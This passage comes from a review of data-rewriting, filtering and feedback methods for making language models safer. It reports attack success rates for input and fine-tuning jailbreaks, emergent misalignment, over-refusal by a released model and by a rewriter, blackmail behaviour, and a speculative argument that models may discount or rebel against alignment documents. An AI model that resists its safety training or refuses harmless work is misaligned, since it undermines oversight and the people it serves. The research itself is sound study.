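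The changes caused little measurable loss of ability. The average score on nine benchmarks was 42.8% with the original text and 42.9% with rewriting, refusals and moral lessons. But some of these tests were too hard for such small models, so a loss might not have shown up. All the models scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, barely above chance, and below 8% on GSM8K. The evidence on unnecessary refusals is less reassuring. Maini and colleagues found no increase on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, although they mention a modest one in their introduction. Minder and colleagues later found that the released model often refused harmless requests.

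### When the safety texts should start

Developers who add safety texts to pretraining also need to know when to introduce them. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested this with the same ingredients in runs of 600 billion tokens. One model received them from the start. Two others trained only on text rated safe for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and then received them. A fourth trained only on text rated safe throughout, to show the effect of filtering alone.

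The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of the run produced the safest base models and the safest instruction-tuned models. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best in all three tests, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag marks. Against automatically optimised prompts, however, starting at 20% or 60% worked best even with SafeBeam, and timing made no clear difference with ordinary sampling.

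Sam and colleagues suggest that very early safety training may teach shallow rules before the model understands the subjects involved. Their measurements of the models' internal activity neither confirm nor exclude this. A simple classifier using that activity separated harmful from harmless texts most accurately in models that had received the tags from the beginning. Those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling, so a model can represent harm clearly without avoiding it. Li, Chen and colleagues linked clearer representations to better detoxification in the 4chan experiment, but they relied on steering to exploit them. SafeBeam may make similar use of the representations in Sam and colleagues' models.

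The models that started earlier also saw more safety text in total. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety text. This is reasonable, but it depends on differences between four schedules, and the error bands appear to cover repeated sampling from each model, not repeated pretraining.

On ability, the early start did slightly better.

| Safety texts introduced | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
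|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| After 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

It is still unclear how much knowledge rewriting saves. More than four-fifths of the difference between the first and last rows comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, which suggests that rewriting preserves facts that filtering would throw away. But in an earlier experiment by Maini and colleagues, the TriviaQA score fell from 34.6% with filtered text to 33.0% when they added rewritten text. The large gap between the two groups' scores suggests that they ran the test differently.

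### Unsafe behaviour learned from safe text

Li, Tang and colleagues dispute the assumption behind both filtering and rewriting that safe training text makes a model safe, because a model can combine harmless facts into something harmful. This is hard to study with web text because nobody knows everything the training data contains, so they built an artificial world called MedSafetyWorld. It contains invented relations between medical compounds and health outcomes, some safe and some dangerous.

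Statements in this world are either forward or reverse. A forward statement starts from a compound and gives its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". It counts as harmless even when the effect is dangerous, since patients need to know about side effects. A reverse statement starts from an effect and names a compound that produces it. Only reverse statements about dangerous effects count as harmful, because they are what someone who wants to hurt another person would ask for.

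Even if the developers remove every harmful statement, the model still learns which compounds are dangerous from the forward statements. It also learns from the safe outcomes how to reverse a forward statement. By combining the two, it can answer a question whose answer was not in its training data.

The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens from this world and then fine-tuned them to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused direct requests. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded anyway.

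| Treatment of the pretraining text | Attack through the input | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful statements | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove everything about dangerous outcomes | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Remove harmful statements, add safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing everything about dangerous outcomes worked, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The version with safety reflections, which are short verdicts on the preceding text, scored 75.0%.

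Rewriting did worse than simple filtering on both attacks, the reverse of what Maini and colleagues found on web text. The kind of harm involved probably explains the difference. The rewritten statements described the outcome as dangerous but presumably still connected it to the compound, and here that connection is itself the harmful information. Rewriting is meant to keep knowledge, so it suits text where the problem is an insult. A rewriter can remove the word "vermin" from the forum post and keep the chemistry, but it can't make instructions for poisoning someone harmless without removing the knowledge itself.

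The experiment may overstate the weakness of rewriting. It used a fixed template to rewrite text, whereas a language model could omit the compound's name or make the statement vaguer. The artificial world also has so few kinds of relation that reversing one is easy. Combining harmless facts into a real weapon takes far more skill, and we cannot infer from a 135-million-parameter model when larger ones will acquire it. Still, the argument applies to any corpus that contains the ingredients of a harmful answer, however good the rewriter is.

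### Safety verdicts inside the text

Li, Tang and colleagues also tried their reflections on real text. They split educational web pages into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier judge each one. They inserted its verdict after the segment, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. An unsafe verdict also ends the document, so the model learns to stop after making one. These reflections are much shorter than the moral comments that Minder and colleagues inserted, and they come at regular intervals. Maini and colleagues had placed their tags at random, so a tag could come before the passage it was meant to mark.

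They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text. The SFT answers contained the same verdicts, beginning with one about the user's request. They compared this model with SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues released, and with an ordinary model that had safety examples in its SFT data. All three refused nearly all direct requests. The model with reflections was the most resistant to attacks through the input, and the other two were easy to attack. SafeLM had different SFT data, so its pretraining may not have caused its weakness.

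Fine-tuning on harmful examples widened the gap between the models. The attack success rate rose above 75% for the ordinary model and SafeLM, and SafeBeam still left SafeLM above 60%. The rate was 7% for the model with reflections. These results are for a setting in which a company keeps the weights and offers fine-tuning as a service. The company mixes about 30 of its own SFT examples into the customer's data, which Li, Tang and colleagues did for all the models. For the model with reflections, it also starts each answer with the marker that prompts a verdict. Without both measures, much of the protection disappears.

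| Model with reflections | Company keeps control | Company has no control |
|---|---|---|
| After harmless fine-tuning | 0% | 20.75% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 7% | 79.5% |

Reflections therefore offer little protection for published weights against a determined attacker. A company that keeps control of its weights could more simply run a separate safety classifier on the model's answers. The main comparison doesn't include this option, although the researchers already had a suitable classifier with only 0.6 billion parameters. Building the verdicts into the model may still work better, but that needs to be tested.

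To test whether pretraining contributed anything, the researchers trained another model to write verdicts only during SFT. It recognised 80.4% of unsafe answers, compared with 91.2% for the model that was also trained to write verdicts during pretraining. The SFT-only model gave slightly fewer false alarms, with 2.3% of its unsafe verdicts wrong, compared with 5.1% for the other model. Both models withstood harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, verdict-writing faded quickly in the SFT-only model and lasted much longer in the other.

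This is some of the best evidence that training on the same lesson in both pretraining and SFT works better than training on it in SFT alone. It does not show how the stages interact, because the comparison lacked a model with verdicts only in pretraining. The gain may also shrink with scale. The model trained on verdicts in both stages recognised unsafe text better at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but the SFT-only model improved quickly with size. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models might need verdicts only in a later part of pretraining, which would reduce the cost.

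### Removing dangerous knowledge

The case for filtering is stronger when the goal is to keep a model from learning something. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with facts related to biological weapons, using a public set of questions that stands in for truly dangerous knowledge. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, or about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used for the last 50 billion tokens, sent such documents to a classifier and kept those it approved. The whole pipeline used less than 1% of the training compute, far less than the rewriting in the Arabic experiment.

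On 868 questions chosen to be hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the model with the milder filter scored 33.9%. Random guessing would score 25%. The filtered model's MMLU score was one point lower, at 44.7%, and it did slightly better on three other general tests. Filtering did not cause the large loss of ability seen in MedSafetyWorld, probably because dangerous biology is a narrow part of what a model needs to know.

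The rival method was circuit breaking, a form of post-training that changes the model's internal activity on harmful text so that little of the original information remains, while leaving its activity on harmless text alone. Before any tampering, it did about as well as filtering overall. Circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

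Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect under further fine-tuning, even when the new data were ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same articles did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. When O'Brien and colleagues trained on text about the forbidden subject, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards lasted. The researchers admit that someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands, but they expect good data to be harder to obtain. The public questions and documents had cost over $200,000 to create.

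Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, but those with circuit breaking did not. An AI system with a search tool can find such information itself, although a user with the same tool often could too.

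Each method therefore covers a weakness of the other, and models with both also resisted some other attacks better than models with either one alone. However, fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt defeated every defence. The models also had no formal instruction tuning, so the experiment does not show what RLHF and filtering would add to each other.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried something close to rewriting. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to include false technical details and mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The papers brought no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions, so rewriting still has no demonstrated advantage for removing dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the papers made the model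 familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that rewriting each paper separately failed to create a consistent set of false beliefs.

### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering made Maini and colleagues' model more likely to comply with harmful requests, yet it protected O'Brien and colleagues' models well. O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way). Precise facts come from a few documents, and a model not trained on those documents cannot easily reconstruct the facts. Willingness to insult someone or attempt a harmful task requires no special facts, so removing examples of it has little effect.

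They tested this idea on two instruction-tuned models from Maini and colleagues' project, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning attacks only slightly better on average and was much more vulnerable to one type of prompt-based attack. Circuit breaking protected both models. The models were small, and the filtered one was not the full version with refusals and moral lessons. But the result agrees with the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% after filtering, and it comes from a different group using different attacks.

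MedSafetyWorld complicates the distinction a little, because its models reconstructed facts from related ones. Filtering out a subject works if it also removes the facts from which a model could infer the rest. A keyword list that catches whole areas of biology research may do this. Filtering out knowledge that is spread across ordinary text, such as how to deceive someone, would be much harder.

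### When further training teaches bad behaviour

Propensities can also be changed by adding examples, such as documents about well-behaved AI systems, instead of removing them. Tice and colleagues' models kept most of the benefit of such documents through SFT and DPO, and the benefit survived further, harmless fine-tuning. But the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice in one field, makes a model misbehave in many others.

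Elasticity would predict the first result. The result is also consistent with a later test of documents about Anthropic's constitution by Cho, Tice and colleagues, in which the reduction in blackmail lasted through fine-tuning on mathematics. That study did not include fine-tuning on harmful examples, so it does not test the second result.

Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the new examples directly contradict the earlier training. Something similar happened to Baines and colleagues' fictional charter once a few fine-tuning examples contradicted it. Good documents seem to help when later training does not cover their subject, but much less when it contradicts them. Anyone who lets customers fine-tune a model therefore still needs to check the customers' data and test the resulting model.

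### Which failures remain untested

The table combines these results with a few from earlier sections. "Untested" means that no experiment discussed so far isolates that method's effect on that failure. Most entries come from small models, and the RLHF row relies on OpenAI's experiment with rewards for good character traits, in which all the models had the same pretraining.

| Method | Attacks through the input | Harmless fine-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning | Harmful information in the prompt | Emergent misalignment |
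|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering toxic or harmful text | Can make them easier | Slightly worse | Little help | Untested | Untested |
| Filtering dangerous knowledge | Helps | Helps | Helps for up to 300 million tokens | Fails | Untested |
| Rewriting alone | Worse than filtering in an artificial world | Small gain on web text, worse than filtering in an artificial world | Untested | Untested | Untested |
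| Rewriting with refusals and moral lessons | Weak in an independent test | Helps | Fails | Untested | Untested |
| Safety verdicts in pretraining and SFT | Helps | Helps, less without company control | Helps only with company control | Untested | Untested |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | Untested | Helps | Untested | Untested | Does not prevent it |
| Safety examples in SFT alone | Weak | Fades | Fails | Untested | Untested |
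| Circuit breaking | Helps | Fades quickly | Fails sooner than filtering | Helps | Untested |
| RLHF or similar reinforcement learning | Some help | Untested | Some help against bad medical advice | Untested | Untested |
| Rewriting combined with RLHF | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

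## Methods that rewrite data and train on feedback at once

Some methods combine rewriting and feedback so closely that they are hard to classify as either data rewriting or preference training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) had a model rewrite its own harmful answers, then used reinforcement learning on an AI's judgements. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) replaced expert solutions with ones the model wrote itself. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin et al., 2026) moved both rewriting and feedback into pretraining. In the two studies that measured safety, rewriting alone helped, and adding feedback gave better results overall. But the rewriting model has usually been through SFT and RLHF, so rewriting may pass on the effects of those methods instead of replacing them.

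### Rewriting a model's own answers

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. They then told the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle and then improve the answer. In its new answer, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

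They repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, using one of 16 principles each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers from the RLHF model. This stage uses data rewriting, but it is also SFT because it rewrites example answers instead of web text.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a pretrained model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices replaced human judgements of harm, but people still judged helpfulness, and the rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF.

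Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation. The model trained only on rewritten answers was more harmless than the model it had learned from, which had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful. It was less harmless than a model whose RLHF also used human judgements of harm, and less helpful than both. After reinforcement learning on AI feedback, it became more harmless than either RLHF model.

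Part of that advantage comes from a change in the crowdworkers' instructions. In this test they were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, but the RLHF model was trained on earlier human judgements, which often favoured evasive answers. Also, every run with AI feedback started from the model trained on rewritten answers, so we can't calculate whether the two stages reinforce each other. Bai and colleagues expected the rewriting stage to help mainly by giving reinforcement learning better answers to start from.

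The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed little. The criticisms were often inaccurate, and large models rewrote their answers almost as well without them. Too much reinforcement learning made the model harsh with users, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

### Replacing the expert's answers with the model's own

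An expert's solution to a mathematics problem may contain steps that the model would almost never write. Zhao and colleagues argue that this gap makes SFT unstable. If $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is the process that produced the example answers and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, estimating the model's expected reward from those examples requires weighting each one by

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)}.$$

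When the two are very different, most weights are close to zero and a few are huge. A handful of examples then dominates the estimate, which changes a lot from one batch to the next. Zhao and colleagues bring the weights closer to 1 by changing the examples before training, in three steps:

1. The model tries each problem ten times. If any attempt reaches the correct answer, one correct attempt, chosen at random, replaces the expert's solution.
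2. If all ten fail, the model reads the expert's solution and solves the problem again in its own words, also ten times. One correct retelling becomes the example.
3. If this fails too, the expert's solution stays.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% of about 48,000 problems ended at the first step, 24% at the second and 16% at the third. The model assigned much higher probability to its own solutions than to the expert's, but only slightly higher probability to the retellings. These probabilities appear to be totals over whole answers, so they also depend on length.

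The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics tests. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) is an existing variant of SFT that multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, so very unlikely tokens have little effect on training.

| | Before | SFT | Rewriting + SFT | DFT | Rewriting + DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.67 | 23.23 | 30.33 | 36.61 | 42.03 |
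| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.41 | 11.39 | 19.14 | 22.54 | 24.05 |

Ordinary SFT made the Llama model worse, while SFT on the rewritten examples made it better. Combining rewriting with DFT improved scores by less than the sum of their separate gains, by 1.7 points for Qwen and 6.2 for Llama, as one would expect if both reduce the influence of text the model would not have written. Using only the model's own solutions raised Qwen's DFT score by 2.2 points, using only the retellings raised it by 1.8, and using both raised it by 5.4.

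The theory only loosely explains the gains. Zhao and colleagues set the denominator of the weight to 1 instead of calculating it, which gives the same weighting as DFT. This weighting is no longer a true correction for the gap, although they describe their training as unbiased.

### Why keeping the best answer resembles reinforcement learning

Choosing a correct answer from ten attempts is a form of best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a scorer keeps the best. Fine-tuning on the winners has nearly the same goal as RLHF with a KL penalty. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's answers to a prompt that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win, one of the $n$ draws must be $y$ and the other $n-1$ must score lower. If ties are rare, the winners therefore follow approximately

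$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,F(y)^{n-1} = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big((n-1)\ln F(y)\big).$$

This is the KL-penalised optimum with $\ln F(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Supervised training reproduces the distribution of its examples, so a model trained on enough winners approaches $\pi_n$ without reinforcement learning.

The reward here depends on an answer's rank rather than its raw score, which limits how much one round can change the model. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely. With $n = 16$, the top answers become 16 times as likely and a middle-ranked one becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence from the original model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8. A larger change requires raising $n$ or repeating the procedure with the new model.

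The effect of best-of-$n$ also depends on the training text. The two models in the earlier worked example behaved badly 45% and 9% of the time. If a perfect scorer picks the best of four answers, it keeps a bad one only when all four are bad, so the rates fall to 4.1% and 0.007%. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but the odds ratio rises from 8.3 to about 650, whereas RLHF with a fixed reward and penalty would leave it at 8.3. The same $n$ selects more strongly in the cleaner model because its bad answers rank lower. Real scorers make mistakes, and a short fine-tuning run would not reproduce such small differences.

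When the scorer only checks correctness, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the kept answers follow the model's own distribution restricted to correct ones. This distribution is the KL-penalised optimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. As with the correctness rewards discussed earlier, abuse stays as common among the correct answers as it was before. The expert solutions that these answers replace may all have been polite, so the rewriting can remove good conduct from the training set.

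Using this method for alignment would require a judge of conduct in place of the answer key. The model's own refusals could serve as examples for requests it sometimes refuses, and for others it could rewrite an expert's refusal in its own words. The Llama result suggests that such examples would harm other abilities less than refusals in an unfamiliar style. But Zhao and colleagues did not test this, and judging harmlessness is much less reliable than checking a number. Staying close to what the model would write could also be the wrong aim when its habits are the problem. In Anthropic's work on blackmail, much of the improvement came from revising answers to fit a constitution better.

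### Rewriting and judging during pretraining

Tan and colleagues at Meta bring these techniques into pretraining. Their method, Self-Improving Pretraining, splits each document into the text so far and the next 128 tokens. A post-trained model can rewrite those 128 tokens. It also judges several candidate continuations, which can include the original, the rewrite and outputs from the model being trained. That model then learns either by imitating the best candidate or through DPO, with the best candidate as preferred and the worst as rejected.

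The method changes only the continuation. In the forum post about well water, the learner would still see the insult to the family uphill, but would train on a continuation that does not urge anyone to attack the family. Tan and colleagues argue that rewriting whole documents would keep the learner from seeing unsafe text, and so from learning to steer away from it.

Tan and colleagues trained the rewriter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for copying safe continuations exactly and for turning unsafe ones into text that the judge rated as safe and well written. A learner that only imitates the rewrites, with no judge in its own training, therefore still depends indirectly on the judge's ratings.

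For the main tests, they continued the pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows the safety results on web text chosen to include a lot of unsafe material. Safety is the average score on five tests, out of 100. Quality is the percentage of comparisons the new model won against the model before this training, so 50 means no change.

| Training | Safety | Quality, ordinary text | Quality, unsafe text |
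|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the original text | 75.5 | 54.5 | 52.6 |
| Imitate the rewrites | 86.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Imitate the better of a rewrite and one attempt | 85.0 | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| DPO on 16 attempts | 88.9 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| DPO on 16 attempts and the original | 91.1 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| DPO on 16 attempts, the original and the rewrite | 88.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Imitate one unjudged attempt | 99.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

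Imitating the rewrites achieved about 70% of the best safety gain over ordinary training, but it did not improve quality. DPO improved both safety and quality. The best run used no rewrites, and adding them lowered the safety score by about two points. Rewriting seems to have become unnecessary once the learner had many attempts of its own to choose between, though a two-point difference between single runs may mean little.

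The safety score can be misleading, because the model in the last row had collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols, which the judge rated as safe. In the best run, the safety score for continuing unsafe web text rose from 68.0 to 93.4, but the score on a set of unsafe requests rose only from 39.5 to 49.0. The training taught the model to continue text safely, but an assistant also needs to handle unsafe requests.

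Tan and colleagues also trained the same model from scratch, with at most one attempt per passage, which tests more directly whether rewriting can replace feedback. Safety was 85.2 with the original text, 96.7 with rewritten continuations, and 97.5 when the model imitated either its own attempt or the rewrite, whichever the judge preferred. Rewriting alone therefore produced nearly all of the safety gain. On ordinary text, however, the model trained on rewrites won only 1.6% of comparisons with the original Llama model, while the model trained with judged attempts won 32.4%. Such poor text may have inflated the safety scores, since even the model trained from scratch on the original text scored higher than the fully trained Llama model (76.9).

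Tan and colleagues used a judge without a rewriter to train for factuality and general quality. Training for factuality raised the average factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6, and training for quality produced a model that won 86.3% of comparisons with the original. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge both in training and in most of the tests, so part of these gains may be specific to that judge. But scores also rose on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, from 22.4 to 27.7 in one version. Training for safety did not improve factuality, and training for factuality did not improve safety, so the judge has to assess each one separately.

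The method is slower than ordinary pretraining. Comparing 16 attempts in pairs takes 120 judgements for each passage. Tan and colleagues tried comparing each attempt with only one common alternative, but the results got worse. They also measured safety on pretrained models without SFT or RLHF, so the benefit may not last in a finished assistant. They ran reinforcement learning after a related method, which inserts reasoning steps into midtraining text. Average accuracy on reasoning tests was 0.38 with that midtraining and 0.12 without it. This shows that altered text can make later reinforcement learning more effective for reasoning, but it does not show the same for conduct.

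### What the rewriter passes on

Most rewriters depend on instruction tuning or RLHF, the methods that rewriting is supposed to replace. An RLHF model wrote the constitutional revisions. Maini and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Llama, and the Arabic rewriter learned from GPT-4. Tice and colleagues generated their documents about AI systems with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A developer who trains on such text can skip some post-training only because another developer has already done it.

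Errors can pass into the data in the same way. Tan and colleagues had to fine-tune their Llama rewriter because the standard version refused to rewrite unsafe text. In a less careful pipeline, those refusals could have ended up in the corpus or left the worst passages unchanged. A rewriter that tends to flatter or be too cautious would probably spread that tendency across millions of documents, where it would be harder to find than in a few thousand example answers.

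Tan and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter base model, so they conclude that it was not simply copying a larger judge. That comparison tests the effect of the judge's size but not of its post-training, since a base model has had none. To measure what a model inherits from a rewriter's post-training, researchers could rewrite one corpus with versions of the same model taken before SFT, after SFT and after RLHF, using the same instructions each time. If the models trained on these corpora behaved differently, the difference would come from the rewriter's post-training.

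One reply is that people could decide what the rewriter does. Constitutional AI supports this to some extent, because its 16 written principles are much easier to understand than the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels. But a model still has to interpret the principles. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles, the harmlessness scores of the revisions hardly changed. This suggests that much of the result came from what the model had already learned about harm, though the evidence is weak because many of the principles were similar.

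Human experts could also write the examples from which a rewriter learns. The Arabic rewriter learned from only 10,000 pairs of texts, fewer than the example answers in InstructGPT's SFT. A base model fine-tuned on pairs written by editors would learn the editors' judgement instead of GPT-4's. This would still be supervised fine-tuning on human examples, but of the rewriter rather than the final model. In principle, then, a rewriter doesn't have to inherit anything from RLHF. In the main version of Constitutional AI, the model that chose between answers had only been pretrained, and Bai and colleagues expected that careful prompting could eventually make the helpful RLHF model unnecessary too.

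### Whether models discount generated text

Rewriting also depends on the new model learning from generated text as it would from any other. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online post labelled speculative by its writer, argues that capable models will recognise documents written to improve their behaviour. They might then give these documents less weight or, worse, conclude that their developers had tried to deceive them and adopt a rebellious character.

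The post relies on an experiment by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements matching aliases to people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement carried one of two random tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that didn't. The researchers then trained the model on new statements without any questions. The model made more use of those with the reliable tag, although nothing in the new data showed that they were true.

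The effect was small but grew with model size. However, in a more direct test of the aliases, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on generated documents that presented false claims as fact, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Before this training, the model rated documents on most subjects as obviously machine-written, yet it came to accept many of the claims. Labelling every document as synthetic and meant to instil a false belief made little difference, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge. Training the model beforehand on an explanation of the technique made no difference.

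Slocum and colleagues found one change that did block learning, which was to train the model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claims. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role and that its ordinary answers had not changed. A model that learned good conduct as a role in the same way might drop it in other settings.

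These experiments concern facts, and values may behave differently. They are also small. Slocum and colleagues' main runs used about 20 million tokens per false claim, compared with the 5.5 billion tokens of good examples that Tice and colleagues used. In the discussion under the post, its writer adds that larger models with a more consistent picture of the world might represent alignment documents differently from real knowledge, as the Llama model did with implausible claims. A commenter replies that a model would have to recognise the documents during pretraining, or remember them in detail later, and that by then they would already have influenced the model.

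Another commenter proposes telling the model that the texts are synthetic and what they are for, and the writer agrees. Tests of such notices by Slocum and colleagues suggest that this would have little downside. In data rewriting, the same openness would favour pipelines that keep an insult and comment on it over those that replace a threat with mild disappointment and present the result as what the person wrote.
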